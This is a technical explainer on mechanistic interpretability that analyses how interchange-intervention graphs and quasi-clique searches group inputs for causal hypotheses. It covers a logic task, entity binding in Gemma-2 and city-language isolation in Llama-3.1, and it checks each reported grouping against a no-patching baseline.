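Researchers had looked for such cliques before. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied a version of BERT that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differ by one word, and some pairs contain "not". The researchers hypothesized that BERT first computes how the two differing words are related, for instance that every pug is a dog, and then reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not".

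Geiger, Richardson and Potts ran swaps between all 2,678 examples at one location in the network, about 7 million in total, and found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. These are small parts of the dataset, but chance would not produce them. In a graph of this size whose edges are decided by coin flips, the expected number of cliques of any given size above 20 is less than one hundred-millionth. The largest clique also contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (the more specific words in the pairs), so it wasn't a random sample. Larger cliques may well exist, since they tested only one location and used a shortcut to search the graph.

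In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used the size of the largest clique to compare two networks on a harder version of the task, with sentences that combine words such as "every", "no" and "not". A BERT model got 88 per cent of the test cases right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46 per cent. For each network, they sampled 1,000 examples it had answered correctly. Almost every variable in their hypothesis had a sizeable clique in BERT, while the cliques in the LSTM were much smaller. The LSTM's wrong answers can't explain this difference, because the samples excluded them.

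However, Pîslar and colleagues point out that a single failed swap is enough to break a perfect clique. In their own graphs, they give a pair of inputs a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The average weight in a group is its IIA, and the researcher chooses how low it may fall. Li and colleagues keep the strict rule for drawing an edge but accept groups with a few missing edges.

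They also mention causal feature learning as a source of similar ideas. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) groups images by their effect on some behaviour. In its main example, a horizontal bar in an image makes the behaviour more likely. A hidden factor also makes the behaviour more likely and puts a vertical bar in the image. Both bars therefore help to predict the behaviour, but adding a vertical bar to an image has no effect on the behaviour. Grouping the images by what they predict gives four groups, one for each combination of bars. Grouping them by what happens when someone changes the image gives only two, with and without a horizontal bar.

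Chalupka and colleagues prove that, with rare exceptions, each predictive group lies within a single causal group. Experimenters can therefore sort images by prediction first, which needs no intervention, and then test one image from each group. Interchange tests have no such shortcut, and Li and colleagues try every pair.

If image A has the same effect as B, and B has the same effect as C, then A has the same effect as C, so the images automatically fall into separate groups. Interchange-consistency also differs here, because A can be consistent with B, and B with C, when A is not consistent with C. Cliques can therefore overlap, and someone has to choose which ones to use.

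*Input swap graphs*, an online post, describes a related method that needs no hypothesis. Its graph records what happens when a single component of the network receives one input in place of another. Researchers look for communities of inputs that they can swap without affecting the network's output, then for properties that stay the same within each community but differ between communities. Those properties suggest which variable the component carries. Li and colleagues' method starts from a named variable, so it also tests whether the output changes when it should.

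### Searching the graph

A group that may lack a few edges is a quasi-clique. Li and colleagues require a density of at least 0.98 in all their experiments. Finding the largest such group is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large graph, and *Cohesive Group Discovery in Interaction Graphs under Explicit Density Constraints* (2025) notes that several different groups may tie for the largest. They therefore use a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back:

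1. The program counts the edges of every input and takes the ten inputs with the most as starting points.
2. From each starting point, it adds the input that leaves the group with the highest density.
3. It repeats this until any further input would bring the density below 0.98.
4. It keeps the largest of the ten groups.

The program then removes this group from the graph and looks for another, up to a number of groups the researcher sets. Whatever is left at the end becomes the last group, even if its members agree poorly with each other. In the logic task, the search found one group and the remainder formed the second.

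Because density is an average, a group with high density can still include an input that doesn't belong. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and a density of 0.98 allows 99 of them to lack an edge, so one input could have no edge to any of the other 99. *Maximum Edge-based Quasi-Clique* (2026) points out that part of a quasi-clique need not be a quasi-clique. In this example, the input without edges and any other member form a pair with a density of 0. *Maximum Degree-Based Quasi-Clique Search via an Iterative Framework* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which every member must have edges to a given share of the others. At 0.98, each input in a group of 100 would need edges to at least 98 others, which would exclude the input without edges.

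The search also keeps adding inputs as long as the threshold allows, so a density close to 0.98 within a group results from how the program builds groups and is not evidence for the hypothesis. The evidence has to come from the group's size, whether its members have something in common, and tests on inputs the search did not use.

### The first pass on the logic task

The search found a pattern that makes sense. In the extracted group, *o*<sub>4</sub> was false for nearly all inputs, while in the rest it was true. Swaps within each group mostly succeeded, and swaps between the groups often failed.

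Li and colleagues explain this by noting that when *o*<sub>4</sub> is false, *o*<sub>5</sub> is the same as *o*<sub>3</sub>, so a direction that carries only *o*<sub>3</sub> will look as if it carries the answer. When *o*<sub>4</sub> is true, the answer is "true" whatever *o*<sub>3</sub> is, so the direction no longer looks as if it carries the answer.

They don't calculate what score this explanation predicts, but it is easy to do. Assume that *o*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub> and *o*<sub>3</sub> are each true half the time, independently of one another, and that the direction carries *o*<sub>3</sub> and nothing else. A swap then replaces the base's *o*<sub>3</sub> with the source's and leaves the base's *o*<sub>4</sub> alone:

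$$\text{network's output} = o_4(b) \lor o_3(s), \qquad \text{prediction} = o_4(s) \lor o_3(s)$$

The two can differ only if the base *b* and the source *s* have different values of *o*<sub>4</sub>. This variable is true for a quarter of all inputs, so it is false for both inputs in 9/16 of pairs and true for both in 1/16. The swap succeeds in all of these pairs.

In 3/16 of pairs, *o*<sub>4</sub> is true for the base and false for the source. The network answers "true", which matches the prediction only if the source's *o*<sub>3</sub> is true. In another 3/16 it is the other way round: the hypothesis predicts "true", and the network agrees only if the source's *o*<sub>3</sub> is true. Half of the swaps succeed in both cases, which gives

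$$\text{IIA} = \frac{9}{16} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{3}{16} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{3}{16} = \frac{13}{16} \approx 0.81$$

This is close to the measured 0.78. If the direction carries *o*<sub>3</sub> imperfectly, and 5 per cent of the swaps within the groups failed as a result, that would produce about this difference. Other simple explanations fit less well. Under the same assumptions, a direction that carries only *o*<sub>4</sub> would score 0.63, and one with no effect on the output would score 0.53. Li and colleagues also ran DAS for *o*<sub>3</sub> itself, and it pointed to the same token and layer.

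The calculation also shows how the greedy search could go wrong. Two inputs with different values of *o*<sub>4</sub> are interchange-consistent only if *o*<sub>3</sub> is true for both. Inputs with *o*<sub>4</sub> false and *o*<sub>3</sub> true therefore have the most edges, connecting them to 7/8 of all inputs, and without noise all ten starting points would be such inputs. But each of these inputs belongs to two large cliques, one containing all inputs with *o*<sub>4</sub> false (three quarters of the total) and the other containing all inputs with *o*<sub>3</sub> true (half).

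At the start, adding a member of either clique keeps the density at 1. If the program breaks ties by taking whichever input comes first in a randomly ordered list, it will end up in the smaller clique about one time in four. All ten searches would make the same choice, so the extra starting points would not help. The search by Li and colleagues evidently found the larger clique, but a researcher who doesn't know the formula should shuffle the inputs and run the search again.

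Even the larger clique can include some inputs that don't belong, because the threshold allows them. With 1,000 inputs, the 750 for which *o*<sub>4</sub> is false form a perfect clique, and the program can then add 15 for which *o*<sub>4</sub> is true before the density drops below 0.98. So if a rule describes a group well with a few exceptions, those exceptions may come from the search rather than the network.

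The two groups differ in *o*<sub>4</sub>, which indicates that the answer depends on *o*<sub>4</sub> as well as *o*<sub>3</sub>, a dependence the first hypothesis lacked. But the groups don't show which formula the network uses. If it computed (*o*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub>) ∧ (*o*<sub>2</sub> ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub>) from a single copy of *o*<sub>3</sub>, changing that copy would have the same effect on every output, and the graph would look the same. Li and colleagues choose between the formulas only after repeating the procedure on *o*<sub>4</sub>.

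### Comparing each group with no patching

A high IIA within a group means little if the network would have matched the predictions without any swap. One can check this by leaving the base run alone and comparing its ordinary answer with the hypothesis's prediction. Li and colleagues do not report this baseline for their groups, but it follows from the same assumptions as before:

| *o*<sub>4</sub> in the base | *o*<sub>4</sub> in the source | Share of pairs | Matches with patching | Matches without patching |
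|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 9/16 | 100% | 50% |
| True | True | 1/16 | 100% | 100% |
| True | False | 3/16 | 50% | 50% |
| False | True | 3/16 | 50% | 50% |
| All pairs | | 1 | 81% | 53% |

Only the group where *o*<sub>4</sub> is false supports the hypothesis, although patching appears to work equally well in both groups. In this group, the answer is "true" for half of the inputs and "false" for the other half. The unpatched network matches the source's answer half the time, and patching raises this to 100 per cent. The direction must therefore carry something that decides the answer for these inputs.

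When *o*<sub>4</sub> is true, every answer is "true", so the hypothesis never predicts a change, and a swap passes if the network still answers "true". A direction that has no effect on the network's output would also score 100 per cent. Li and colleagues describe the alignment as "locally faithful" within each group, but for this group the test can't distinguish a faithful alignment from an irrelevant one. Swaps between the groups do no better than the baseline either, so the whole difference between 53 and 81 per cent comes from pairs in which *o*<sub>4</sub> is false for both inputs.

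One way to put this into a single number is to measure how much of the possible improvement over the baseline a swap achieves:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

For all pairs together, this is (0.81 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.6. For the group with *o*<sub>4</sub> false, it is 1. For the group with *o*<sub>4</sub> true, it is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, as it should be, because the test could not have failed in that group.

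Without this check, the method can find spurious groups. Suppose DAS had returned a direction with no effect. Each swap would leave the base's answer unchanged, so two inputs would be interchange-consistent whenever they had the same answer. The graph would split into two cliques, one for "true" and one for "false", which together cover every input. All swaps within a clique would succeed and all swaps between them would fail, an even cleaner pattern than the real one. In this task, the overall IIA of 0.53 would reveal the problem, because it is no better than the baseline. But when there are several groups, the overall score can't show which ones succeed because their answers are constant. The smaller clique that the greedy search might find, with *o*<sub>3</sub> true throughout, is another such group, since all its answers are "true".

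The earlier studies took precautions against this. Geiger, Richardson and Potts warn that a clique is meaningless if all its examples have the same relation between the two words, since no swap within it should then change the output. They designed their search to return only cliques with swaps that changed the output. Geiger and colleagues called a pair impactful if the hypothesis predicts a different output after the swap, and required each clique to contain at least one such pair. The group with *o*<sub>4</sub> true would fail this requirement.

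But requiring only one impactful pair is a weak test, because a clique of several hundred inputs could pass even if almost all of them had the same answer. The baseline is more informative because it shows how many of a group's successes required patching. In the group with *o*<sub>4</sub> false, half of them did.

### Recognising new inputs

The graph covers only the inputs in the sample, so Li and colleagues train a classifier on the group labels to predict which group a new input belongs to. They describe the inputs in two ways. One uses properties that a person has chosen, here the truth values of *o*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub> and *o*<sub>3</sub>. The other uses the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in the network's activations at the token and layer under study.

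For the SAE features, the classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, so researchers can see which few features matter. Researchers train the classifier on 80 per cent of the inputs and test it on the other 20 per cent. In the logic task, both classifiers could identify which group unseen inputs belonged to, and their predictions mostly agreed.

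Properties chosen by the researcher are more useful than SAE features for stating an explanation. They give rules such as "this direction determines the answer when *o*<sub>4</sub> is false", which anyone can apply to a new input before running the network. This rule covers three quarters of all inputs, but the researcher can find it only by thinking of the right properties. SAE features require less foresight, but they are harder to interpret and, like probes, may reflect information that the network contains but doesn't use.

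An accurate classifier shows that the boundary between the groups isn't an accident of the sample, but not that the hypothesis is true on one side of it. If the direction had no effect, the groups would be the inputs with the answer "true" and those with the answer "false", and a classifier could easily learn that distinction from *o*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub> and *o*<sub>3</sub>. A more direct test is to use the classifier to select new inputs, run swaps between them, and compare the results with those obtained without patching. Li and colleagues run such swaps when they apply the method to a pretrained language model, but they don't make the comparison.

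## What the grouping finds in pretrained language models

Li and colleagues also applied their method to two pretrained language models. Nobody knows the right formula for these models, so they had to use the groups to identify where a hypothesis holds, without a known answer to check the groups against.

### Finding an entity by its position

The first experiment is on entity binding in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small chat model. Each prompt describes ten people filling ten containers and then asks about one of them. With Li and colleagues' template and word lists, a prompt might read:

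> John fills a cup with beer. Mary fills a glass with wine. Bob fills a bottle with water. Sue fills a mug with juice. Tim fills a jar with milk. Kate fills a pitcher with coffee. Dan fills a bowl with tea. Lily fills a flask with soda. Max fills a tumbler with cider. Eva fills a chalice with punch. Who filled the jar?

The answer is Tim, and the model answers more than 98 per cent of such questions correctly. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the relevant group and then retrieves the person at that position. Li and colleagues count from 0, so the position here is 4.

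To test this, they copied the whole layer-15 residual stream vector at the last token from a source prompt into a base prompt. Suppose the prompt above is the base and the source asks about its own first group. If the hypothesis is right, the model will answer "John", whoever comes first in the source. If the swap only copied the source's answer, the model would usually answer something else.

Li and colleagues took 512 correctly answered prompts and ran swaps in both directions within each of the 130,816 pairs. Only 24 per cent of the pairs had an edge. The well-interpreted group contained mostly questions about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the other group mostly questions about positions 3 to 8. The hypothesis therefore works at the start and end of the list but not in the middle.

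They then trained two classifiers to select new prompts for the well-interpreted group, and tested the swaps among the prompts that each one selected:

| How the classifier selects prompts | IIA | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Position 0, 1, 2 or 9 | 90% | 81% |
| SAE features | 98% | 97% |

The density is lower than the IIA because an edge requires both swaps to succeed. If each swap succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the reverse swap, both succeed in 81 per cent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), which is the density measured for the position rule. By the same reasoning, a density of 24 per cent for the whole graph corresponds to an IIA of about 49 per cent.

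If swaps from the four outer positions succeed 90 per cent of the time, those from the six middle positions must succeed about 22 per cent of the time to give an average of 49 per cent. This rough estimate assumes that the questions are spread evenly over the ten positions and that a swap's success depends only on the position in the source.

When both prompts ask about the same position, the hypothesis predicts no change, so the model would pass without patching. If the four outer positions are equally common, this happens in a quarter of pairs, which gives a baseline of 25 per cent. Patching raises the score to 90 per cent, which is 87 per cent of the possible improvement. The last token's activations therefore carry the position for these prompts.

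Li and colleagues take the SAE classifier's better results as a sign that the model itself represents the boundary between the groups. But a classifier can also raise the IIA by selecting fewer prompts, so the two rows of the table are comparable only if the selected groups are similar in size.

### What happens in the middle of the list

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found the weakness in the middle in *Mixing Mechanisms* by plotting the results for each position. Li and colleagues chose the task to see whether their method would find the same boundary automatically. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also identified what the model uses besides position.

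Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts in which different mechanisms lead to different answers. Here is a shortened example in the same style, without the liquids:

- **Base:** John fills a cup, Mary a glass, Bob a bottle and Sue a mug. Who filled the mug?
- **Source:** Mary fills a bottle, Bob a cup, John a glass and Sue a mug. Who filled the cup?

The source's answer is Bob, in the second group. After the swap, the model's answer to the base question shows which signal it followed:

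| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Mary |
| Lexical | The group with the cup | John |
| Reflexive | A pointer to Bob | Bob |
| None (the swap has no effect) | | Sue |

The reflexive mechanism follows from the order in which the network processes tokens. The activations at "John" can't record that he fills a cup, because "cup" comes later, so the model can't answer "Who filled the cup?" by looking for a name marked with "cup". The activations at "cup" can store a pointer back to John, which the model retrieves when it processes the question and uses to find the name.

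Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the activations carry a pointer or the answer itself by using source prompts whose answer did not appear in the base prompt. If the swap had copied the answer, the model should have output it, but it did not. The model did output the missing answer when they patched one layer later, after retrieval had begun.

With 20 groups in the prompt, the positional mechanism almost fully determined the answer at the two ends of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, so the position signal there is imprecise but still present. For the remaining behaviour, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism if the question asked for the first item in a group, as in "Who filled the cup?", and mainly on the lexical mechanism if it asked for the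 last.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the candidate answer in group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\ \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbb{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbb{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here *i<sub>P</sub>*, *i<sub>L</sub>* and *i<sub>R</sub>* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The first term is a bell curve, so it also gives some support to neighbouring groups. Its width σ depends on the position. The other two terms each support a single group. The weights *w* and the width are fitted to the results of the swaps.

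On a task about musicians, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's, where 1 means identical. A model that picks out one group by position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all 20 answers as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with a single position lowered the full formula's score to 0.85. For questions whose answer comes first in its group, leaving out the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while leaving out the lexical term hardly changed it.

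A missing edge in the interchangeability graph shows that at least one swap failed, but not what the model answered instead. The model might have named the person next to the right position, followed a pointer to someone else, or kept its original answer. The prompts about positions 3 to 8 are those left over after the search, and they need not share a mechanism.

Li and colleagues use 20 names, ten per prompt, so if the names are drawn at random, the source's answer is missing from the base prompt in half of all pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model relies on the noisy position signal in such cases. Failures in the middle therefore probably have at least two causes: a pointer that overrides the position and a position signal that is too blurred. Some swaps may also fail because they are made at layer 15. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the last token of this model collects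 the information in layers 16 to 18, so the base prompt may still add its own signal after the swap.

The model adds up the same three signals for both groups of prompts. In an ordinary run, all three point to the same person, but a swap makes them conflict. The well-interpreted group consists of the prompts for which the position signal is strong enough to determine the model's answer after a swap.

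The boundary also depends on the length of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of 3 to 20 groups and found that position becomes less reliable in the middle as the list grows, so there is no reason to expect the rule "positions 0, 1, 2 and 9" to work for a list of 20.

Newer models may rely less on position. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the swaps on 22 models. Thirteen of them, including Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen models, encode token positions the same way at every layer, and in these the positional mechanism had the largest share of the three. The other nine, including Gemma-3 and Gemma-4, vary the encoding between layers, and in these the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share.

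Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in these design choices. Removing the position encoding from the layers that attend to the whole text roughly halved the ratio of positional to other retrieval. Grouping would probably find a smaller well-interpreted group for the positional hypothesis in such models, though nobody has reported trying it.

### Isolating the language of a city

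The second experiment uses factual recall. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether researchers can change one fact about an entity inside a model without changing others. For a city, the facts are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. If a subspace carries only the language, copying it from Tokyo into Paris should make the model say that people in Paris speak Japanese without changing its answer that Paris is in Europe.

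The benchmark scores the two requirements separately. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the chosen attribute to the source's value. The isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes alone. Ordinary DAS trains only for the first. Huang and colleagues proposed multi-task DAS, which trains for both by minimising the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{cause}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{F \leftarrow s}(b),\ A(s)\big)$$

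$$L_{\text{iso}} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{F \leftarrow s}(b^*),\ A^*(b)\big)$$

*F* is the subspace, and *A*(*s*) is the source city's value for the chosen attribute *A*, here its language. The prompt *b* is about the base city's language, while *b*\* is about one of its five other attributes, *A*\*. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. The first loss is low when the language changes to the source city's, and the second is low when the other attributes stay the same.

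The two goals conflict, as Huang and colleagues' results for language in Llama2-7B show:

| Method | Cause, new cities | Isolation, new cities | Cause, new prompts | Isolation, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74.0 | 36.3 | 54.0 | 27.7 |
| Multi-task DAS | 51.7 | 86.4 | 20.0 | 90.3 |

Multi-task DAS isolates language much better but changes it less often. Language and country were especially hard to separate for all five supervised methods in the study.

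Li and colleagues trained multi-task DAS for language on Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 14 and the last token of the city's name. They sampled training pairs about language five times as often as pairs about the other attributes. Even so, the IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3 per cent.

They then built the interchangeability graph, which had a density of about 10 per cent. The search separated out the English-speaking cities first, then the Spanish-speaking ones. Swaps within each group matched the hypothesis about 98 per cent of the time. The remaining cities formed a group with a very low IIA.

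### Why the language groups are weak evidence

The 98 per cent means much less than the similar results for the outer positions in the first experiment. San Francisco and London are both English-speaking, so swapping their languages should change nothing. Since the method keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly, the unpatched model would match the hypothesis for 100 per cent of the pairs within a language, slightly more than with the swaps.

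A subspace with no effect on the answer would produce almost the same groups, because each language would form a perfect clique. English and Spanish are the most common languages in the benchmark, so the search would probably find them first and leave the other cities in one last group with poor agreement.

The low density also fits this explanation, since it would be the share of pairs with a language in common. If, for example, 28 per cent of the cities were English-speaking and 14 per cent Spanish-speaking, these two languages alone would give a density of 0.28² + 0.14², or about 10 per cent.

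Li and colleagues instead conclude that multi-task DAS could isolate language only by "collapsing the target representation", leaving a subspace that separates a few large language clusters but loses finer distinctions. But if this subspace controlled even the difference between English and Spanish, swapping it between San Francisco and Madrid should turn each city's answer into the other's. Such pairs would have edges, and the search should have grouped English-speaking cities with Spanish-speaking ones. The search separated them, which suggests that the swaps usually fail to change one language into the other.

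The subspace may still have some effect. If the IIA of 14.3 per cent and the density of 10 per cent come from the same pairs, roughly 9 per cent of pairs succeeded in one direction only. Most of these pairs probably differ in language, with one swap changing the answer as predicted. Any evidence that the subspace carries language therefore comes from the swaps between languages, not from the 98 per cent within them.

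Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on SAE features that assigned new cities to the groups with 90 per cent accuracy. But the classifier used the model's full activations, so it could recognise English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities even if the subspace had no effect. The most important features were only loosely related to the languages.

The low score also doesn't show that multi-task DAS generally fails at this task. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the closely related Llama-3-8B and reported a cause score of 55.8 and an isolation score of 77.9, averaged over the attributes of cities. The paper's own method, which trains another network to choose the tokens and the subspace, scored 76.9 and 90.9.

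In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, DAS scored 70 per cent for language at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that Li and colleagues used. Half of the prompts in that test ask about a different attribute, so a swap with no effect would score about 50 per cent. Even if DAS got that entire half right, it must have succeeded on at least 40 per cent of the questions about language to score 70.

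Such swaps can also work with coarse clusters. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and tests them on the same benchmark. Using only the regions' centres gave a score of 64 for language, about as good as the full method. This suggests that a city's cluster can carry much of the information about its language.

The low IIA may therefore be due to the subspace Li and colleagues found, or to how they trained it. They could check whether the subspace carries any information about language by testing only pairs of cities with different languages. The unpatched model would score 0 per cent on these pairs, so every success would have to come from the swap.

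## Building a better explanation from the groups

A failed hypothesis is more useful if its failures suggest how to fix it. Researchers have used groups of inputs to improve hypotheses in two ways. One is to find what distinguishes the groups and add it to the hypothesis as a new variable. The other is to keep several simple hypotheses and use each one only for the inputs it explains.

### Adding the variable that separates the groups

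In Li and colleagues' logic task, the right answer is *o*<sub>5</sub> = (*o*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *o*<sub>2</sub>) ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub>. They started with *o*<sub>5</sub> as the only variable. The first pass split the inputs by whether *o*<sub>4</sub> = *o*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *o*<sub>2</sub> is true, so they added *o*<sub>4</sub> and *o*<sub>3</sub> as separate variables.

They then repeated the procedure on *o*<sub>4</sub>. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a nearly perfect direction for it at token 81 in layer 7, and a weaker one at token 78 in layer 5. They chose the weaker one because an imperfect alignment may carry only part of the variable. They then built a new interchangeability graph, and in its well-interpreted group *o*<sub>1</sub> was always false. They concluded that the network builds *o*<sub>4</sub> from *o*<sub>1</sub> and *o*<sub>2</sub>, which completes the formula.

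| Variable | Nearly perfect site | Imperfect site used for grouping | Variable the groups pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *o*<sub>5</sub> | End of the prompt | Token 77, layer 7 | *o*<sub>4</sub> |
| *o*<sub>4</sub> | Token 81, layer 7 | Token 78, layer 5 | *o*<sub>1</sub> |

The order of the tokens helps explain these sites. Suppose each of the five solved examples takes 14 tokens: six symbols, five commas, an equals sign, the answer and a line break. Counting from 0, token 77 is the comma after *t*<sub>3</sub>, token 78 is *t*<sub>4</sub> and token 81 is the final equals sign. At token 77, the network can already compare *t*<sub>1</sub> with *t*<sub>3</sub>, which gives *o*<sub>3</sub>. At token 78, it can compare *t*<sub>2</sub> with *t*<sub>4</sub>, which gives *o*<sub>1</sub>. It can't compute *o*<sub>2</sub> or *o*<sub>4</sub> until *t*<sub>5</sub> appears at token 80.

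### A group in which the test cannot fail

The second pass provides weaker evidence than the first. If *o*<sub>1</sub> is false, *o*<sub>4</sub> is false too, whatever *o*<sub>2</sub> is. The high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in this group is therefore automatic, as it was in the first pass for inputs with *o*<sub>4</sub> true.

One can also calculate what to expect if the direction at token 78 carries *o*<sub>1</sub> and nothing else. A swap then gives

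$$\text{network's output} = \big(o_1(s) \land o_2(b)\big) \lor o_3(b), \qquad \text{prediction} = o_4(s) \lor o_3(b)$$

where *b* is the base and *s* is the source. If *o*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub> and *o*<sub>3</sub> are each true half the time and independent, the results are:

| *o*<sub>1</sub> in the base | *o*<sub>1</sub> in the source | Matches with patching | Matches without patching |
|---|---|---|---|
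| False | False | 100% | 100% |
| True | True | 75% | 75% |
| True | False | 100% | 75% |
| False | True | 75% | 75% |
| All pairs | | 88% | 81% |

Patching improves the result only when it changes *o*<sub>1</sub> from true to false. So all the evidence comes from swaps between inputs that differ in *o*<sub>1</sub>, while in the first pass it came from swaps within a group.

Li and colleagues report a high IIA within both groups, which is hard to reconcile with 75 per cent for the inputs with *o*<sub>1</sub> true. The second group may contain a different mix of inputs, since it is whatever the search left over. A direction that carried *o*<sub>2</sub> would also explain the high IIA, since it would give 100 per cent in both groups (*o*<sub>4</sub> equals *o*<sub>2</sub> whenever *o*<sub>1</sub> is true). But if the token count above is right, the network can't compute *o*<sub>2</sub> at token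 78.

Better evidence for *o*<sub>1</sub> comes from a separate experiment, in which Li and colleagues ran DAS directly for *o*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub>, *o*<sub>3</sub> and *o*<sub>4</sub>. It located *o*<sub>1</sub> at token 78 in layer 5. Without patching, the network would match the hypothesis's prediction for a change in *o*<sub>1</sub> alone in 88 per cent of pairs. Patching a direction that carries *o*<sub>1</sub> should raise this to 100 per cent. A score well above 88 per cent would therefore show that the direction affects the answer in the way *o*<sub>1</sub> should.

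The groups were not necessary for this search, because Li and colleagues knew the formula and could have looked for *o*<sub>1</sub> from the start. They are useful to a researcher who doesn't know the formula, because they suggest which variable to look for next.

### Choosing between two equivalent formulas

The formula (*o*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub>) ∧ (*o*<sub>2</sub> ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub>) gives the same answers as (*o*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *o*<sub>2</sub>) ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub> but has different intermediate steps. It combines *o*<sub>3</sub> with each of the other two variables and never computes *o*<sub>4</sub>. Li and colleagues conclude that the network uses (*o*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *o*<sub>2</sub>) ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub>, because the two passes led from *o*<sub>5</sub> to *o*<sub>4</sub> and then to *o*<sub>1</sub>.

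The first pass does count against one version of the other formula. Suppose the network had already computed *o*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub> at token 78 in layer 5. Swapping *o*<sub>3</sub> at token 77 in layer 7 would then come too late to change that result, and could affect only *o*<sub>2</sub> ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub>:

$$\text{network's output} = \big(o_1(b) \lor o_3(b)\big) \land \big(o_2(b) \lor o_3(s)\big)$$

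If the network combined *o*<sub>1</sub> and *o*<sub>3</sub> this early, only 75 per cent of swaps among inputs with *o*<sub>4</sub> false would match the prediction. Li and colleagues found nearly perfect agreement in that group, so the network probably doesn't combine them this early.

It could still combine them later. The nearly perfect direction for *o*<sub>4</sub> at token 81 is evidence against this, because it suggests that the network has already joined *o*<sub>1</sub> and *o*<sub>2</sub>. But a direction that records how many of the two are true would pass the same test, since *o*<sub>4</sub> is true exactly when that number is 2. The network could then find the answer in one step, by checking whether

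$$(o_1 + o_2) + 2\,o_3 \ \geq\ 2$$

with true counted as 1 and false as 0. This procedure follows neither formula. To check for it, one could measure the activations along the direction at token 81. They should form two clusters if the direction carries *o*<sub>4</sub> and three if it carries the count.

Li and colleagues report no search for *o*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub> or *o*<sub>2</sub> ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub>, so they have tested only one of the two formulas directly. That matters because a network can pass the tests for both. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two incompatible algorithms for this and found that each had a perfect IIA at several places in the network.

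Looking at only one group makes such mistakes more likely. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a system that copies its first input to the output and ignores the second. If both inputs are always equal, a causal model in which the second input determines the output passes as a valid abstraction. It fails when the inputs differ. One commenter suggested that such an explanation should state when it holds, in this case when the inputs are equal. The author replied that adding this condition would make the predictions correct but not make the model a good mechanistic explanation.

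The first group in the logic task is similar, because the explanation "this direction carries the answer" predicts correctly there but names the wrong variable. Li and colleagues could correct the mistake because they also looked at inputs outside the group, where *o*<sub>3</sub> and *o*<sub>5</sub> can differ.

### Giving each hypothesis its own inputs

Adding variables makes sense if the network computes one formula for all inputs. If the network is at different stages of a computation for different inputs, several hypotheses may fit better than one. Pîslar and colleagues therefore define a combined causal model, which assigns each input to one of several hypotheses that share the same inputs and output. For each input, only the assigned hypothesis's variables have values.

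Their example divides the addition task by the size of *X*:

| *X* | Intermediate variable | Example | Value of the variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | *X* + *Y* | 2 + 7 + 5 | 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| 4 to 6 | *Y* + *Z* | 5 + 7 + 2 | 9 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 7 to 10 | *X* + *Y* + *Z* | 8 + 1 + 5 | 14 | 14 |

The table only illustrates the definition and is not a finding about GPT-2-small. In the last row, the variable is already the full sum. This is the trivial model, which makes no claim about intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial model:

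$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

In the example, 400 of the 1,000 sums have an *X* of 7 or more, so the strength is 0.6.

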